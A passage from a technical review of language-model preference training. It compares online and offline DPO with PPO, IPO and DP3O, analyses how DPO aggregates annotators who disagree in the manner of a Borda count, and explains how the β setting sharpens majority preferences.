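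On APPS, another set of programming problems, iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at all three sizes tested, even though it trained on fresh answers and test cases made its labels nearly perfect. At 34 billion parameters, the model solved 34.2% of introductory problems within five attempts after iterative DPO, compared with 38.6% after SFT and 44.4% after PPO. At 7 billion parameters, PPO also scored slightly below SFT, solving 29.4% compared with 30.0%.

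The iterative training data for APPS were only partly fresh. When the model failed to write any correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues took the preferred answer from the dataset. For the hardest problems, training therefore compared the model's failures with programs it was unlikely to write.

PPO also received a lot of tuning. The first version, with batches of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalising the rewards' estimated advantage over the average, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. This improvement was more than twice PPO's final lead over iterative DPO, so with less tuning, DPO could have appeared better. PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for us to infer from their scores how much fresh answers contribute.

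### The same loss on stored and fresh answers

Tang and colleagues isolated that contribution by using the same loss, IPO, for both kinds of data. IPO is a close relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two answers' log-probability ratios towards a fixed target. They used four public comparison datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and people's votes between chatbots.

An 11-billion-parameter model, standing in for human judges, relabelled all the comparisons. The offline runs trained on these comparisons directly. The online runs used them to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled answers from the current policy. The policies also had 770 million parameters. The 11-billion-parameter model also judged the results.

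At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. If anything, the experiment favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but used one fixed setting for the online runs. Both methods eventually got worse as they moved further from the starting model, because both were fitting an imperfect substitute for the judge.

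Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, repeated the comparison with the DPO loss itself, using Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same preference data. For the online run, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, including the number of gradient steps.

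With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO led by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

### Why there should be no gap

In many practical systems, the labeller has information that the stored comparisons lack, so an advantage for online training is unsurprising. The labeller may have trained on a much larger dataset, or it may run a generated program to check whether it works. In these controlled experiments, however, the reward model's only preference data was the set of comparisons that offline DPO used. Sampling more answers from the policy adds no human judgements, and passing the existing judgements through a reward model can lose information but not add any.

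Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should reach the same policy under ideal conditions. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the lowest DPO loss, and let $\hat r = \beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be its implicit reward. Reward-model training minimises the same loss over rewards. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, $\hat r$ is therefore also the best-fitting reward model. Putting it into the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives

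$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \hat\pi$$

Reinforcement learning ends where DPO already was. This holds for any number of comparisons, however poor their coverage.

Xu and colleagues seem to prove the opposite, that DPO has solutions that RLHF can never reach. Their counterexample, like the three-answer case in the previous section, works only if the reference model gives some answer zero probability. The equivalence does not hold in Song and colleagues' coverage theorem either, because the theorem caps only the reward model's outputs. To explain the gap, we have to find a condition of the equivalence proof that fails in practice. The reward model and the policy may not learn the same rewards, or training may not find the optimum.

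### Do fresh answers simply cover more?

Online training exposes the policy to more varied answers than a fixed dataset does. To test whether this explains why online training works better, Tang and colleagues fully shuffled the comparisons from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. The offline policy saw the same prompts, answers and labels as the online policy, but in random order. It did hardly better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, except on the chatbot votes, where it came close to the online result.

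Training on better answers didn't help either. When both answers in every pair came from the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, the offline policy improved only slightly on the starting model. These pairs show which of two very good answers is better, but the model being trained would rarely write either one. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model.

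These experiments suggest that coverage isn't the whole explanation, though it may still matter. An answer can be in the dataset but come up in training when the policy can learn little from it. With a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred answer, training on the shuffled data worked as well as online training, so how much timing matters also depends on the loss.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared families of methods on simple artificial problems and on language models, using the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback datasets. Training on answers sampled from the current policy helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy already produced them often, offline training could be enough.

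An invented example shows why training on fresh answers can work better. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an excellent answer has a quality of at least 4. The model writes an excellent answer about once in 32,000 attempts, so a fixed dataset sampled from it will rarely contain any, even if the model later improves. If one round of training raises the mean to 1, excellent answers appear about once in 740 fresh attempts. At a mean of 2 they appear about once in 44, and the labeller can start to reward them regularly.

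### Is the search for a good policy easier?

The equivalence proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Tajwar and colleagues point out that methods with the same theoretical optimum can perform differently because real training has limited data and computation. In their analysis, training on the policy's own answers quickly shifts probability onto some of the high-reward answers. Methods that only imitate good answers raise the probability of all of them and shift probability more slowly. DPO shares part of this advantage because it also lowers the probability of rejected answers, and they found that the benefits of doing this and of sampling fresh answers add up.

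Swamy and colleagues tested a different version of this idea. Additional examples can make a problem easier to solve even if they contain no new information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the starting digits already determine the solution. If fresh comparisons helped for this reason, adding more should help too. They nearly tripled the number of comparisons by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

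However, tripling the data from one version of the policy does not test whether later versions need new data. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that they do. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified how the current policy's answers help when a reward model trained on old data labels them. They also observe that one could in theory compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. But no practical method searches every possible text, and sampling from the policy is one way to find its errors.

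Both runs in their experiment used the same DPO penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a stronger penalty doesn't explain the gap. Song and colleagues' HyPO, which added such a penalty to DPO, still performed worse than PPO.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The remaining possibility is that a separate reward model learns more from the comparisons than the policy does. Swamy and colleagues measured how well different models predicted preferences on comparisons not used in training. The reward model did best, followed by a policy trained without a reference, and the DPO policy did worst. The models ranked in the same order when picking the best of many new summaries.

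Tang and colleagues' preference models were also more accurate than their policies. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored comparisons correctly. The online policies ranked only about half or slightly fewer correctly, yet produced better answers. Among the offline policies, those that ranked more accurately did not reliably produce better answers. Accurate ranking is evidently more useful in the model that labels answers than in the policy itself.

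Swamy and colleagues attribute the reward model's advantage to a generation-verification gap, which exists when judging an answer takes a simpler rule than writing one. In a maze, for example, checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model gives a finished answer a single score, while a policy has to choose each token with regard to everything that might follow. DPO builds its implicit reward from those token choices.

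On this account, the reward model quickly learns a simple rule from limited data, because neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that are optimal under simple rules, while offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons through complicated rules. The two methods can therefore reach different policies even if their models can represent the same rewards. The difference should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

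Several experiments support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues then constructed two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO gained at most about one percentage point over offline DPO. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the answer in the right order. Judging this requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out. Online DPO did not improve results on this task, although another round of offline training still helped slightly.

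Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries also make coverage much easier, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 2.5 billion two-token texts. On the ROUGE-L task, if the reward model had failed to learn the reference summaries, it would give poor labels, and that alone would make online training fail.

Another of their experiments fits the simple-judge account less well. It replaced the original comparisons, which came from many different models, with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO, even though it still used a separate reward model. The gain returned when online DPO started from the DPO policy and sampled new answers from it. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from keeping the answers close to the current policy. The two explanations are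 compatible, since a good judge is most useful when it scores answers that the policy is likely to write.

### Better labels without fresh answers

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found a way to measure part of the judge's contribution separately. Their method, DP3O, fits a reward model to the stored comparisons and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer is really better. DPO then trains on the same stored answers with a softer target:

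$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, whose target is always 1. With a smaller $\alpha$, the reward model's estimate counts for more. Suppose the estimate is 60% and $\alpha = 0$. Training then pushes the two implicit rewards apart until they differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and pulls them back together if the difference exceeds that. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing them apart, however close the two answers were in quality.

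The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A larger reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and eight new answers per prompt. Each win rate below is the average of two, one against the SFT model's answers and one against the dataset's preferred answers. Two columns show the results when the researchers randomly reversed some of the training labels.

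| Method | Correct labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With correct labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without adding new answers, so that half must come from the reward model's labels. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but iterative DPO was still almost five points ahead. Its remaining lead could come from fresh answers, or from choosing the best and worst of eight answers, which gives a clearer contrast than most stored pairs.

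They also trained DP3O with probabilities from a DPO policy in place of the reward model's. It did worse, so softer labels alone are not enough and the source of the probabilities matters. Their explanation resembles Swamy and colleagues'. For a set $\mathcal F$ of possible preference models, $n$ comparisons and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, they bound the expected error of the best-fitting model by

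$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the true ones. A larger set of possible models raises the bound, and squaring the number of models roughly doubles the comparisons needed to keep the bound the same. Neural networks don't form a finite set, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how the error grows. To check that a policy is more flexible than a reward model, Zhang and colleagues trained both on randomly reversed labels. The policy memorised the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than chance.

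DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, its length-corrected win rate was 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. DP3O reduced but did not eliminate DPO's losses in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model's score fell from 46.3% after SFT to 38.7% with DPO and to 43.3% with DP3O.

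### When stored comparisons are good enough

The columns with reversed labels show that online training can make results worse. If 90% of people prefer one answer to another, reversing 45% of the labels means the preferred answer wins only 54% of recorded comparisons. A reward model trained on such data makes many mistakes, and iterative DPO then trains on its choices as if they were certain. Picking the highest and lowest of eight scores also favours answers that the model has scored very inaccurately. At this noise level, the average win rate fell with every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. Offline DPO used the same bad labels but didn't build new comparisons from them.

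Few real datasets are that noisy, and iterative DPO still beat offline DPO when 30% of labels were reversed. But DP3O beat both, and took 42% less training time than iterative DPO. A developer with an unreliable labeller may do better to soften the stored labels than to generate new answers.

Offline training is also a reasonable choice when the starting model already writes good answers fairly often, or when the stored answers came from that model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on the chatbot votes, imitating the preferred answers worked about as well offline as online. They also found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Most of these controlled studies used models of that size or smaller, so they don't show how large the gap is for the biggest models in use today.

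## What does DPO learn when people disagree?

Online and offline DPO both fit a single reward to all annotators' labels. If the annotators want different things, the loss function determines how their disagreement is resolved, whether or not the developer has thought about it. For this reason, An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining people's preferences.

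If user type $u$ makes up a share $w_u$ of the annotators and has the reward function $r_u$, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y') = \sum_u w_u\,\sigma\big(r_u(y)-r_u(y')\big)$$

The labels in DPO's dataset are samples from these averaged probabilities.

### Averaging choices and averaging rewards

In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the reward gap, so if B leads A by 1 and C leads B by 1, C must lead A by 2. When preference probabilities are averaged over different types of people, their log-odds generally don't add up this way. Shirali and colleagues prove this with two equally large types, one of which gives three answers rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other 1, 2 and 4. On average, the second answer beats the first 73.1% of the time (log-odds of 1.00), and the third beats the second 80.6% of the time (log-odds of 1.42).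 To match both figures, a single Bradley-Terry model would need log-odds of 2.42 between the third answer and the first, which is a win rate of 91.9%, but the true rate is 91.7%. This small difference is enough for the proof, and the error was nine percentage points in the earlier example with indifferent annotators.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a mixed population should maximise the average reward across types, minus the usual KL penalty. DPO generally doesn't find that policy because it learns from the average of the types' choice probabilities. The logistic function levels off, so this average differs from the probability you get by applying the function to the average reward gap. Suppose half of all people prefer A by 4 and the other half prefer B by 1. The average gap of 1.5 in favour of A corresponds to an 82% preference, but only 63% of the labels favour A.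 If the first half preferred A by 8 instead, the average gap would correspond to 97%, but the labels would still favour A 63% of the time, because the first half already chose A almost every time.

The mismatch grows with the variance of the reward gap across types. If the gap between two answers is similar for all types, DPO comes close to the average.

### Why the ranking follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO's implicit rewards.

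The proof considers one prompt with unlimited comparisons. Both answers in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_x$, and the policy can give each answer any implicit reward $\hat r(y)$. The Borda count of an answer is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}_x}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each implicit reward is zero. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that this condition simplifies to

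$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}_x}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big] = B(y)$$

The left-hand side is the overall win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$, and the right-hand side is its actual win rate. DPO may therefore mispredict individual match-ups, but it gets each answer's overall win rate right. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

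Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the preferences. The newer result holds without this assumption, so it applies even when people disagree.

The theorem ranks answers by how much DPO raises their probability relative to the reference model, so the top-ranked answer may not be the most probable one. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, and B's implicit reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$, B rises to 23%, so the policy still usually answers A. A smaller $\beta$ would move the policy further without changing the order of the implicit rewards.

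Small experiments are consistent with the theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues used numbers between 0 and 1 as the alternatives. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at that number. Half of the population valued higher numbers at double, and the other half valued them at zero. On average, people valued 0.9 more highly than 0.7, but the Borda count is 0.5 for 0.9 and 0.8 for 0.7. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues trained DPO on a problem with 40 answers arranged in a circle and three equally common types of people, whose favourite answers lay ten steps apart. The average reward was highest around the two outer favourites, but DPO preferred answers near the middle one, largely in line with the Borda count.

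Language models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. A typical dataset has two answers per prompt, and a network can't set the reward of each answer independently. The form of the reward also matters, because rewards that are linear in fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024).

### When the majority's favourite loses

With only two answers, the one that wins more of the labels has the higher Borda count, so DPO follows the majority of labels. With three or more answers, DPO may not follow the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of three people and beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

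Borda count nevertheless puts red first. It gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The three people who put blue first each give red a point, because they rank red above green.

If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards make these predictions:

| Preference | Share of people | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
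|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first reverses the majority preference. But each colour's average win rate is the same in both columns, as the proof requires (70% for red). If the reference model gives each colour a probability of one third, a model trained with DPO at $\beta = 1$ would answer red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%.

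How developers prepare the labels can change which answer wins. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting rewards to such labels gives a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. Under this rule, Blue wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. The reason is probably similar, since a single label also counts each pair entirely for one answer.

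### A mild preference against a strong objection

The majority does win in an example from Shirali and colleagues, where 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers and the other 10% find it offensive. In this and the following examples, the Borda count also compares each answer with itself, which counts as a tie.

| Answer | Reward, type A (90%) | Reward, type B (10%) | Average reward | Borda count |
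|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Second | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | 0.53 |

The first answer has the higher average reward, but DPO prefers the second. The minority's objection is 21 times as strong as the majority's preference, but a type B annotator can only express it by rejecting the second answer every time.

The minority still has more influence than its 10% share suggests. Type A annotators prefer the second answer only slightly and choose it 62% of the time, while type B annotators almost never choose it, so it wins 56% of all labels. If type B made up 20% of the population, the first answer would win. If type A annotators always chose their preferred answer, type B would need half the population. The strength of a preference therefore affects the labels by changing how consistently people choose, but it has no further effect once they always choose the same answer.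 If answers were ranked by average reward instead, type B would need only 5% of the population for the second answer to be rejected.

### A compromise that wins narrowly

DPO can also favour an answer that few people put first. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types who judge summaries by length.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
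| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because types B and C usually choose it over a long summary, and types A and C usually choose it over a short one.

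The margin is only about 0.003. Starting from equal probabilities at $\beta = 1$, a policy trained with DPO would produce medium summaries 33.6% of the time and each of the others 33.2%. The optimal policy for the average reward would produce them 26% of the time and each of the others 37%. The Borda ranking would reverse, putting the medium summary last, if types A and B valued their favourites at 4.3 instead of 4.

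If people always chose the summary they preferred, the medium summary would win more clearly, because two-thirds of them would pick it over the short one and two-thirds would pick it over the long one. A majority vote on each pair would also choose the medium summary, so Borda count is not the only method that can favour compromises. But Borda count can favour a compromise even when a majority prefers another option, as it did with red. Halpern and colleagues describe it as rewarding wide acceptability over strong support, and mention the classic criticism that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

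### The choice of alternatives changes the ranking

The Borda count averages over the alternatives in the dataset, so it depends on how often each one appears. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types judge three answers. Type A gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average reward no matter how often each answer appears in the dataset. In the table below, the first two answers always appear equally often.

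| Third answer's share of the dataset | Borda count, first answer | Borda count, second answer | DPO prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | Second |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | First |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | First |

The second answer beats the first 50.2% of the time. The first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. Once the third answer makes up about 3.7% of the dataset, comparisons with it outweigh the second answer's narrow lead, and DPO ranks the first answer above the second, even though people's preferences have not changed.

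An answer can change which of two others wins in this way even if nobody likes it best. Shirali and colleagues give a version of the example with only the first two answers, where the second wins. Adding a third answer that both types rate at 2 raises the first answer's Borda count to 0.62, ahead of the second at 0.55.

The result also depends on how consistently people choose. With equal shares of all three original answers, DPO favours the first. If every reward gap has half its usual effect on people's choices, DPO favours the second, even though the average rewards are the same.

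More data can't fix this, because the dataset here already contains every answer and unlimited comparisons, whereas DPO's earlier errors came from missing answers. The proportions of the answers alone can change which side of a disagreement DPO favours, since each answer is compared with whatever the model that wrote the dataset tends to write, whether that is the reference policy or another model.

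Near-duplicates make these proportions somewhat arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model may write the same answer in many wordings, each of which counts as a separate alternative. In the colour example, suppose green makes up a share $g$ of the alternatives and red and blue split the rest equally. Everyone prefers red to green, 60% prefer blue to green, and 60% prefer blue to red. Red's Borda count therefore exceeds blue's by $0.4g - 0.2\cdot\frac{1-g}{2} = 0.5g - 0.1$, so red wins if $g$ is above 20% and blue wins if it is below. If green were an answer the model tends to paraphrase, the number of paraphrases in the dataset could determine whether red or blue wins.

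### How often the ranking changes in survey data

Constructed examples show that these reversals can happen, but not how common they are. Shirali and colleagues looked for them in the answers to 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They left out questions with fewer than three options and grouped respondents by political leaning. They estimated each group's rewards from the share of its members who chose each option, giving more popular options higher rewards. They then calculated Borda counts with all options appearing equally often, and searched for other frequencies that would change the ranking.

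Such proportions existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of them (9% of all questions) the top choice could change as well. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the alternatives from some options to others was enough. With four options, for instance, a 23% shift could change the shares from 25% each to 48%, 25%, 25% and 2%.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal proportions of each political group, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. Shifting the proportions by 20% changed Borda's top option.

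This analysis is a calculation from estimated rewards, and no model was trained on the answers. The respondents reported their own opinions and plans. They didn't compare pairs of options or judge what a chatbot should say. The analysis also treats each political group as a single type, which turns disagreement within the group into random error. It searched for any proportions that would change the ranking, but a real dataset has only one set, so the share of questions affected in practice would probably be lower. For the other 80% of questions, no change in the proportions altered the ranking as long as every option still appeared. Shirali and colleagues add that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers.

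### Is losing intensity a defect?

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where ignoring the strength of people's preferences does harm. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit a little, but some low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

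A majority vote would have the same result, because it counts people, not how much they care. Many people consider that fair, and it prevents anyone from gaining influence by having extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count can disagree with majority rule even when everyone always chooses the answer they value more. In another example from the same paper, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. But B has a higher Borda count than A, 0.60 compared with 0.57, because B beats C with 90% of the vote, so DPO would prefer B.

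Average reward also has a problem, because a reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model measures only how consistently someone chooses. Someone who picks British spelling every time has a larger gap than someone who rejects an insulting answer nine times out of ten, so the spelling preference counts for more in the average, which few people would want. Shirali and colleagues consider the average the natural way to combine types, but they call the choice a social and policy question and say a policymaker may prefer to give disadvantaged people more weight.

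Developers could ask annotators how strongly they feel. In voting theory, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) analyses ballots on which people mark their strong preferences. If everyone has to mark them, a suitable voting rule can in some cases have a much smaller worst-case loss than any rule that uses only rankings. If marking is voluntary, the worst case doesn't improve, because people might not mark anything.

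People might also exaggerate. Borda count already gives them a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the colour example, the three people who want blue could claim to prefer green to red. Blue would then win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

No training method can reliably recover the average reward without such extra information. Suppose half of all people value B at 3 more than A, and the other half value it at 1 less. B is better on average. If half instead value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, A is better on average. If people always choose the answer they value more, both populations split their labels evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the average, so replacing DPO with RLHF would not help. Knowing which labels came from the same annotator would provide some of the missing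 information.

DPO's results depend on which answers the dataset compares, and this is harder to defend than losing the intensity of people's preferences. Neither average reward nor a majority vote between two answers changes when a third answer becomes more common in the dataset. A developer can avoid some of this dependence, even with anonymous labels, if each pair has enough votes to show which answer the majority prefers. In the colour example, training DPO on the majority's choices puts blue first whatever green's share of the dataset.

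## When does a modest majority become near certainty?

DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, but the ranking doesn't determine how much more often the model gives the first answer than the second. In the colour example, the fitted rewards gave red 51% of the probability and blue 38% at $\beta = 1$. With the same rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, red would get about 95%, although only two of the five people put it first. Sharpening means that a modest lead in the labels becomes a much larger share of the model's answers. The amount of sharpening depends on the split in the labels, the reference policy and $\beta$.

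### The limit for two answers

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset contains many labels for this pair. As with the earlier 70 to 30 split, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards predict this share exactly, so A's implicit reward exceeds B's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The sharpening comes from the conversion of rewards into probabilities. Writing this gap in terms of the policy and the reference, and solving for the policy, gives

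$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula for both RLHF and DPO.

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the odds of A in the labels are 1.5. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 1.5 at $\beta=1$, by $1.5^2=2.25$ at $\beta=0.5$, and by $1.5^{10}\approx 58$ at $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the resulting probability of A.

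| Reference probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

With an even reference, the policy matches the 60% majority for A at $\beta=1$. At a smaller $\beta$, it matches only if the reference favours B by the right amount, which means giving A 40% at $\beta=0.5$ or 2.5% at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference gives A more than that, DPO amplifies the majority. If it gives A much less, B stays the more probable answer, which happens at $\beta=0.1$ when A starts below 1.7%. With an even reference, a $\beta$ above 1 understates the majority, giving A only 55% at $\beta=2$.

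The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards that reproduce these shares, and the reference model gives each policy equal probability, the trained model matches the survey's proportions exactly at $\beta=1$. The probability of the most popular policy rises to 81% at $\beta=0.5$ and to more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

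Training reaches these limits only with enough labels and steps, but the change required can be small. Turning a 60% majority into 98% at $\beta=0.1$ requires changing the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by about 4, less than half the change in the worked example at the start.

### Which values of β developers use

Rafailov and colleagues' default β of 0.1 would turn a 60% majority into 98%, while the 0.5 they used for summarisation would turn it into 69%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, citing papers from 2022 to 2024. The 2023 recipe for Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, used 0.01. Developers may have changed their settings since then, and the range in published papers is weak evidence of what unpublished settings are.

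Within that range, even very small majorities matter. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a 51% majority becomes 60% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.01$. An 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at $\beta=0.1$. But the log-probabilities have to move ten times as far at $\beta=0.01$ as at $\beta=0.1$, so a short training run may stop well before the model reaches the limit.

### When every label agrees

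If all the labels for a pair favour A, then $p=1$ and the odds in the formula are infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives B no probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty has less and less effect as the labels approach unanimity.

The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and five people chosen at random label the pair, all five choose A about a third of the time. With one label per pair, which is common, every pair is unanimous. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately would then learn a 100% preference for A on some pairs and for B on others, depending on who labeled them.

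Whether the model preserves the split in preferences depends on how it generalises. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask the same question in different words, each with one label, and 600 of the labels favour A. A model that treats the prompts alike can't fit all the labels, so its loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% preference for A, whereas one that memorises each prompt's wording can fit them all. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with randomly reversed labels, the policy memorised the labels.

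Developers can also create unanimity themselves by training on only the majority's choice for each pair, which removes every dissenting label. In the colour example, this would push blue's probability towards 100%.

Real training never reaches infinite odds, because developers stop after a fixed number of steps. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF has an additional safeguard because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit unanimous labels.

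Azar and colleagues trace the problem to log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF maximise the average log-odds of winning against the dataset's answers, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they reward near-unanimity heavily: going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), is the loss that Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training. It maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For two answers that appear equally often in the dataset, its optimum works out as

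$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau}\Big)$$

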